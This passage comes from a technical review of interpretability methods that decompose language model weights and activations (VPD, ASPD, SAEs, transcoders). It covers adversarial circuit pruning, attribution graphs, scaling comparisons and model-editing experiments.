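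The practical standard works for a planned edit, since someone who wants to remove biology knowledge can make the edit and check the model on other subjects. It is much less useful for judging whether a decomposition describes the network's computation, because it sets no limit on the damage and nobody can list in advance every ablation that a later analysis will need. A method that isn't meant to match the computation could also pass if its edits had the intended effects. The standard therefore tests whether a decomposition is useful for a task, which is a weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness.

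### A bracket closed by 14 subcomponents

The choice of masks also matters when researchers look for the circuit behind one prediction. Given the prompt `< u , v >`, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket after the v. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the trained subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this prediction alone. They optimised for a high probability on the bracket and penalised the importances so that most fell to zero.

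Ordinary pruning uses the new importances directly as masks, which removes everything outside the circuit, and it left 14 subcomponents. Adversarial pruning uses a mixture of random and adversarial masks, so the circuit has to work whether or not the other parts are present, and it left 158. The 14 subcomponents from ordinary pruning predict the bracket correctly when they run alone but fail completely under adversarial masks.

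The small circuit is still informative. Its main path runs through layer 2's attention, which carries information about the opening bracket to the position of the v. MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 then raise the probability of the closing bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two most influential of these MLP subcomponents from the original model, that probability fell from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so these two subcomponents evidently help the original model choose the right kind of bracket.

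But the main path leaves out the attention in layer 1. In the larger circuit, what this attention carries to the v helps trigger layer 2's search for an opening symbol. Removing layer 1's attention output subcomponents from the original model at the v lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the larger circuit under adversarial masks lowered it to 0.021. But when everything outside the circuit was also removed, the probability stayed close to 1, so an analyst who used ordinary masks would have concluded that layer 1's attention did not matter.

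This is the best evidence for adversarial masks in this case, because the original model provides an independent check. However, part of the fall to 0.015 may reflect general damage rather than lost information about the bracket. Without those subcomponents, the model's top prediction became the end of the document, with a probability of only 0.056.

A second prompt shows a similar gap. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning left six subcomponents and adversarial pruning left 150.

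| Circuit for "her" | Everything else removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they are not specific to one sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six push up "her" but cannot suppress the other pathways, which favour different words. The six work alone because removing everything else also removes those pathways. Pruning with random masks left 14 subcomponents, whose prediction also fell below 0.0005. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete, because the adversary still lowers its prediction from 0.586 to 0.443.

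The sizes of these circuits are less reliable than the contrast in robustness. For the bracket, ordinary pruning used a sparsity penalty twice as strong as the one used in adversarial pruning, which could explain some of the difference between 14 and 158. Both methods also reward giving the right token the highest possible probability, so a circuit can score well by giving that token a higher probability than the model it describes does. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative objective that matches the model's whole output distribution, which would remove this incentive.

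The larger circuits may also include unnecessary subcomponents. With only one prompt, the adversary's masks don't have to work across many texts, so it can exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues limited this by letting it choose masks only for subcomponents that were important somewhere in the original prompt and masking the others at random. Fourteen subcomponents are clearly too few to account fully for the prediction, but some of the 158 may still be in the circuit only to block accidental interference.

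Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the published work on circuits has the same fault, because most methods remove everything outside the circuit or use random replacements. Drori's finding that a pruned circuit could solve a nonsense task, which there was no reason to expect the model to solve, supports this suspicion. The direct evidence from VPD covers only a few prompts in one small model, so it is a better reason to add the test to other studies than to dismiss their results.

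### What an attribution graph leaves out

The circuits for the bracket and for "her" are attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent at one token position, and each arrow estimates how strongly one node directly influenced another on that prompt. If a′ is the activation of the earlier subcomponent, g′ its importance and a the activation of the later one, the arrow's value is

$$\text{attribution} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial a'}\cdot a' \cdot g'.$$

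The calculation stops the gradient from flowing through any other subcomponent to leave out indirect effects. The result is a single number for one input.

Such a number does not show how the later subcomponent combines its inputs. Suppose one unit computes p + q and another computes ReLU(p + q − 1), and both p and q are 1. Both units have a gradient of 1 with respect to each input, so their graphs have identical arrows. But if p becomes 0, the first unit falls from 2 to 1, while the second falls from 1 to 0. The graphs do not show that the first unit adds up evidence while the second requires both inputs.

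Bushnaq and colleagues draw the same distinction between an attribution graph and a computational graph, which can be used to calculate the output. An attribution graph cannot be used to predict anything for a new input without rerunning the original model. Its arrows, like APD's attributions, can also be badly wrong where a function is nearly flat, such as when an attention head puts almost all its weight on one position.

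The bracket graph suggested a useful test. The queries that find the opening bracket did not seem to depend on the comma, so the model might also predict a closing bracket after the u. A closing bracket was indeed its top prediction there, with a probability of 0.119. It was not the top prediction after the comma, presumably because a comma shows that more must follow. However, the graph did not show the rule that combines the evidence for an open bracket with the evidence that the expression is unfinished.

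To recover such rules, researchers need to know how subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities. This is relatively easy for the query, key, value and first MLP matrices, because their inputs are close to linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs. The attention output and second MLP matrices are harder because they come after attention heads or neurons, where any subcomponent could in principle change the effect of any other. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most of these interactions to be weak, because unrelated circuits that interacted strongly would disrupt each other's outputs.

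Bushnaq and colleagues made a first check by measuring how often two subcomponents of the first MLP matrix are important at the same positions while driving the same neurons. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1, which is the score of a subcomponent paired with itself. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which they think may mean that VPD decomposed it badly. The measure is crude because it does not show whether an interaction affects the output. The results give some reason to hope that the rules governing these interactions are simple enough to find, but the check did not identify them.

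### Testing harmful masks on new text

The dispute over robustness is about whether the adversary finds real faults or exploits noise, and a test on new text could tell which. The reported divergences were measured on the same passages that the adversary used to choose its masks. Researchers could instead search for harmful masks on one set of texts, apply them unchanged to another set, and report the divergence there. They should continue the search until the damage on the new texts stops growing, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary number of steps.

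If masks that produced a divergence of 40 on the first set produced one close to 0.24 on the second, the adversary's masks would mostly rely on quirks of particular passages, and Bushnaq and colleagues would be right to discount the result. If the divergence stayed near 40, VPD would be wrong about which subcomponents the model needs. The short description already raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.23, which is a natural limit for the masks too. If the worst masks that carry over to new text raise the loss by more than that, the supposedly unneeded parts matter more than the description implies.

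A second measurement should test whether explanations combine, which is the main reason for wanting robustness. Researchers would start with the subcomponents that matter on one text, add those that matter on other texts, up to a hundred texts, and check the output on every text after each addition. The loss should not rise as the set grows. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They suggest directing the training adversary toward sums of subcomponents that matter on other inputs. Similar combinations would make a good test because analysts would use them.

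Both measurements should also cover the run trained without an adversary and circuits made of ordinary neurons. If VPD held up on new text and on combined explanations while the others did not, that would be strong evidence that its units match the network's computation. If neurons held up equally well, VPD's robustness would not be a reason to prefer its learned units.

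## Whether the methods scale and help with practical tasks

A decomposition can describe a small model well and still be of little use, because it fails on larger models or because a simpler tool does the same job. In the post that announced VPD on 5 May 2026, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) narrated, Bushnaq and colleagues called their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". They were more cautious in the paper, where they described their 67-million-parameter model as still small and suggested that larger ones might need a better adversary and better predictions of importance. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD's parts were hardly interpretable in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

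### How much of a model each method has covered

A method can be applied to a large model but decompose only a small piece of it, so model size is a poor measure of scale. SAEs have gone furthest in both model size and the share of the model decomposed. Shi and colleagues describe Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs that covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. ITDA has been applied to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although nobody has scored the dictionary it produced for that model. Shi and colleagues put the largest demonstrations of parameter decomposition at about 100 million parameters.

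Neither VPD nor ASPD has come close to decomposing a whole model with billions of parameters. VPD decomposed 28 million weights in a small model. Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which contain about 85 million weights. ASPD has also been applied to Qwen 3 8B, but only to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model.

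VPD also requires extra computation because the network that predicts importances has eight times as many parameters as the model under study. At the same ratio, Qwen 3 8B would need a network of about 64 billion parameters. Larger models may not need the same ratio, and Cao and colleagues used much smaller networks to decompose single matrices. But nobody has shown how small the network can be before its predictions become unreliable.

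### ASPD and VPD on three models

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models: the first MLP matrix of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix of layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B, and the attention output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen 3 8B. They trained every decomposition on 2 billion tokens and aimed for an average of 32 active units per token. The decompositions had 24,576 units for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two models.

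The interpretability scores come from intruder detection, with a language model as the judge and ten trials for each of 200 units. Guessing would give a score of 0.20. In the last two rows of the table, a VPD subcomponent counts as active only if its importance exceeds 0.1.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
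| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with the local loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.02 to 0.04 on either side of each score, so ASPD's lead over VPD is far too large to be noise. PD Transcoder, Cao and colleagues' own transcoder for a single matrix, scored slightly higher than ASPD on Qwen, but the difference was within the margin of error.

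A method could score well on this test with thousands of copies of one clear unit, so Cao and colleagues also measured how much the units overlap. For each pair of units, they divided the number of distinct tokens that activate both by the number that activate either. On Gemma, the average was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD. VPD's parts were evidently active on many of the same tokens, which helps explain why the judge could not tell them apart. Cao and colleagues write that the local loss made VPD's parts more diverse in all three models, but in their figures for Qwen, the overlap rose from 0.18 to 0.24.

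A third test checked whether a unit's effect on its matrix's output matches its label. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and found the latent that each unit affected most. A language model then compared passages that activate the unit with passages that activate the latent, and gave 3 points for a similar meaning, 2 for an uncertain match and 1 for a different meaning. With the score for random pairs subtracted, ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. PD Transcoder again slightly beat ASPD on Qwen, with 0.64.

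This third test may favour ASPD because the reference SAE uses the same BatchTopK rule, target of 32 active latents and nested training loss as ASPD's encoder. Units built around SAE-like features should match another SAE's latents more easily than units built to be robust to ablation.

### The training of the rival method

Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves, and a method's critics rarely tune it as well as its inventors do. Two teams that reached different conclusions about transcoders both named differences in tuning as a possible cause. As Shi and colleagues recount, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three models, but the team behind Gemma Scope later found them strictly worse than SAEs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

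The VPD runs in the comparison used 2 billion tokens instead of the original's about 13 billion, relied on smaller networks to predict importance, and decomposed one matrix at a time instead of all of them together. Cao and colleagues also gave VPD the same loss weights in all three models and describe no search for better ones. Changing one matrix in a deep model may affect the output less than in a shallow one, so loss weights that balance reconstruction against sparsity in GPT-2 may not do so in Qwen.

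Cao and colleagues also found that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, so they wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training to keep the number of active parts near 32. They used the controller for the versions with the local loss but left plain VPD in its original form. This difference does not explain the result, because in a separate check with the controller switched on, plain VPD scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, slightly lower than without it.

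Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's failure to the distance between the matrix and the model's final output, where VPD measures its error. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because VPD scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small and 0.20 in Gemma 2 2B at almost equal distances. The signal from the output passes back through 11 later layers to reach layer 0 of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and through 12 to reach layer 13 of Gemma, which has 26. Adding the local loss, which removes the distance, raised Gemma's score only to 0.25.

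The comparison changes the model, the layer and the type of matrix at once, so it cannot show which of them causes the trouble. VPD might do better on Gemma's first layer or worse on GPT-2's last. Running both methods on the same type of matrix at several depths of one model would separate these explanations.

The study is a recent preprint. As of early October 2026, it seems that the VPD team has not replied publicly and no one has independently replicated the results. Both teams have released their code, so a replication needs computing time more than new methods. For now, the results are good evidence that VPD does not work on larger models with its published settings or similar ones. They make "more-or-less ready" look premature, but they don't show that the approach cannot scale.

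### What counts as an active part

VPD's score depends heavily on how important an evaluator decides a part must be to count as active, a choice that has nothing to do with training. In their own intruder tests on the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's scores improved drastically when they ignored importances below 0.1. With that cut-off, VPD scored about as well as per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

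Cao and colleagues defend the importance cut-off by arguing that dropping the subcomponents below it barely changes the model's loss. The argument is reasonable, because a passage on which a subcomponent has an importance of 0.02 is a poor example of what it does. However, they applied the cut-off only to VPD. The weakest activations of most units are harder to interpret than the strongest, so a fair comparison would remove them for every method.

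In their tests, the cut-off raised VPD's score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, removing about half of ASPD's lead. It barely improved plain VPD's scores on the two larger models, but with both the cut-off and the local loss, VPD reached 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. Cao and colleagues still say VPD cannot produce interpretable components in these models. That is too strong for the version with both changes, because its score on Gemma is well above chance and higher than the 0.29 of their own PD Transcoder. A version of VPD that learns partly from each matrix's output therefore looks more promising than the headline scores suggest.

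### Deleting parts to change one feature

Researchers hope that weight components will let them change one behaviour of a model and leave the rest alone. Cao and colleagues tested a limited form of this. They picked a latent of the separate SAE as the target, estimated which components affected it most, and subtracted up to 50 of them from the original weight matrix. They then ran the edited model on a million tokens and computed

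$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\text{change in the target}}{\text{change in the target} + \text{change in all other latents}}.$$

They also divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of random components, since methods with larger components make stronger edits. A ratio of 1 means that choosing the components carefully was no better than choosing them at random.

| Method | GPT-2: localisation | GPT-2: ratio | Gemma: localisation | Gemma: ratio | Qwen: localisation | Qwen: ratio |
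|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 4.0% | 3.1 | 1.3% | 2.7 | 5.3% | 6.7 |
| PD Transcoder | 4.9% | 3.0 | 1.2% | 4.3 | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| VPD | 1.7% | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than random deletion on any of the models. ASPD and PD Transcoder both did clearly better, but which of the two did best depended on the model and the measure. On Gemma, PD Transcoder had the higher ratio, and its lead was larger when Cao and colleagues edited up to 50 targets at once (4.0 compared with 1.8 for ASPD). On Qwen, ASPD had the higher ratio for several targets, at 11.1 compared with 2.0 for PD Transcoder.

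ASPD's large ratios on Qwen overstate its advantage over the transcoder. The two methods had almost the same localisation for a single target, 5.3% and 5.0%. The ratios differ because the target accounts for about 0.8% of the total change from random deletions with ASPD, compared with about 2% with the transcoder. Someone who wants to edit Qwen would get much the same result from either method.

The localisation scores are also low in absolute terms. Even in ASPD's best single-target result, about 95% of the total change fell on latents other than the target, so the editing was not precise. Some spread is unavoidable, because tens of thousands of other latents can each move a little, and related latents should probably change together. The test also measures changes only at the output of the edited matrix, so it does not show whether the model's text changed as intended.

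When Cao and colleagues removed the ablation loss from the version with the local loss, its single-target ratio fell from 1.1 to 0.4 on Qwen and from 0.7 to 0.4 on Gemma. Training parts to be removable in any combination may therefore help with editing, as Bushnaq and colleagues intended with VPD. But the effect is hard to interpret because even the better versions were close to random.

### Rewriting emoticons by hand

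Bushnaq and colleagues tried a more direct edit on their own model, to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face. After a colon that starts an emoticon, the model would always predict "o". A rule for all colons would not work, because most colons do not begin emoticons. In the second MLP matrix of layer 2, they found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of emoticons and had little or no activity elsewhere, including on the same characters in other uses.

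They chose one and replaced its write direction U with a new one:

$$U_{\text{new}} = -\alpha\,\hat{u}_o,$$

where $\hat{u}_o$ is the direction, of length one, that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. With a reading of −2 and α = 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6 times $\hat{u}_o$ to the residual stream.

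For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), a standard fine-tuning tool that adds a small trainable matrix to an existing weight matrix. The adapters changed the same matrix and learned from either 10 or 947 examples, each containing the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the adapter for predicting "o" after the emoticon's first character and penalised changes to the predictions on the other tokens.

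Bushnaq and colleagues then compared how strongly each edited model predicted "o" with how much its other predictions changed. They measured these side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on general text. The adapters trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both measures. Those trained on 10 examples beat it near emoticons, the setting they had trained on, but did worse on general text.

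The manual edit had an advantage only when examples were scarce, and then only on one measure. Even that comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because training the decomposition had already taken billions of tokens. The adapters also benefited from VPD, because their training examples came from places where VPD marked the subcomponent as important. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, and a better one might disturb the next layer less.

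The experiment shows that an analyst can read what a subcomponent does, decide on a change and get the intended effect without training, but it does not yet show that this is a better way to edit a model when ordinary training data is available.

### Removing German with one number

A later hackathon project at Goodfire used the same decomposition for fine-tuning. Training could only rescale existing subcomponents, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights in almost any direction. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The target was a German loss of about 10.83, which is the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability, with English loss rising by less than 0.1.

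The first attempt rescaled the 16 subcomponents that a ranking had linked most closely to German. It beat rank-one adapters on very small amounts of German text, but the adapters matched and then beat it as the amount grew. Judging by their automatic labels, most of the subcomponents related to foreign languages in general and only one to German alone, which may explain this. Rescaling only that one, which meant training a single number, worked better. It reached the goal with about four tokens of German, while rank-one and rank-four adapters needed 32.

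Saving 28 tokens of German text is worth little in practice, but the side effects on other languages are more interesting. The training objective protected English but, by mistake, no other language. With 2,048 tokens of German, the adapters and the 16-part version often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. The best single-number solution, which reversed the sign of the subcomponent, left French and Spanish almost unchanged. An adapter confined to the same weight matrix still damaged them, so the benefit did not come only from editing the right matrix.

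Changing the single number damaged the model's Italian. On closer inspection, the subcomponent seemed to respond to Italian too, although its label mentioned only German. The label was useful for choosing the edit but could not be trusted to predict every side effect.

The project also had an advantage over the adapters, because both the decomposition and the automatic labelling that identified the right subcomponent had already processed a great deal of German. The adapters might have spared French and Spanish if they had been trained to preserve those languages, but the project did not test this. It also did not compare the method with an SAE. The project's author thought a fair comparison would be difficult because SAE directions are not directions in weight space, though one could subtract a "German" latent from the activations instead.

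### SAEs against simpler tools

SAEs have undergone harder practical tests than any parameter decomposition, with mostly disappointing results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect properties of text from a model's activations. They chose conditions in which a dictionary of clean concepts should help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. Probes built on SAE latents outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes and choosing the best for each task did not consistently improve the results.

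*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested steering and concept detection on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning, while simple supervised methods such as difference-in-means detected concepts best. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts came from a different distribution than the training prompts. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

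All of these tests specify the concept in advance and provide examples of it, which suits supervised methods. An SAE might find a concept that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do. The results are strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors or steering tools where labels exist, but much weaker evidence about their use for discovery. The same distinction applies to VPD. Its edits performed worse than adapters trained on 947 examples, but its labels helped someone notice that most of the chosen subcomponents were not specific to German.

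Researchers have tested a few of the alternatives against similar baselines. AbsTopK performed comparably to difference-in-means, and MFA regions steered Gemma better than SAE latents did, though not as well as prompting. These results suggest that better activation units can close part of the performance gap between SAEs and the baselines. The VPD and ASPD studies include no comparison with a probe or a prompt, so it is unknown whether decomposing the weights would help with the tasks on which SAEs failed.

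### The missing benchmark

Researchers can compare methods that work on activations using SAEBench and AxBench, but no shared benchmark covers weight components, activation latents and neurons together. So far, each team has chosen its own models, sparsity measure and version of the rival method. Barez and colleagues argue more broadly for standard evaluation in mechanistic interpretability and propose a framework with five dimensions, but researchers would still need common models, tasks and baselines to rank methods with it.

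Such a benchmark would specify several layers of a few public models, including at least one with billions of parameters. Each team would train its own method on the same number of tokens, to avoid the doubt about the ASPD comparison. The organisers would define when a unit counts as active before anyone saw the scores, and would report the total compute used by the units and any network that selects them.

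A benchmark would also need to include deliberately bad methods. Shi and colleagues cite a result from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If random or nearly random units do well on a test, a high score on it is poor evidence that a method has found anything in the network.

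The practical part should include detection, steering and editing, with probes, prompts and adapters as competitors. For editing, the organisers should keep secret some of the side effects they test for, as happened by accident with French, Spanish and Italian. An adapter can learn to avoid any damage its training penalises. Interpretable components would be most valuable if they let someone foresee damage that nobody thought to penalise, and no current benchmark measures that.
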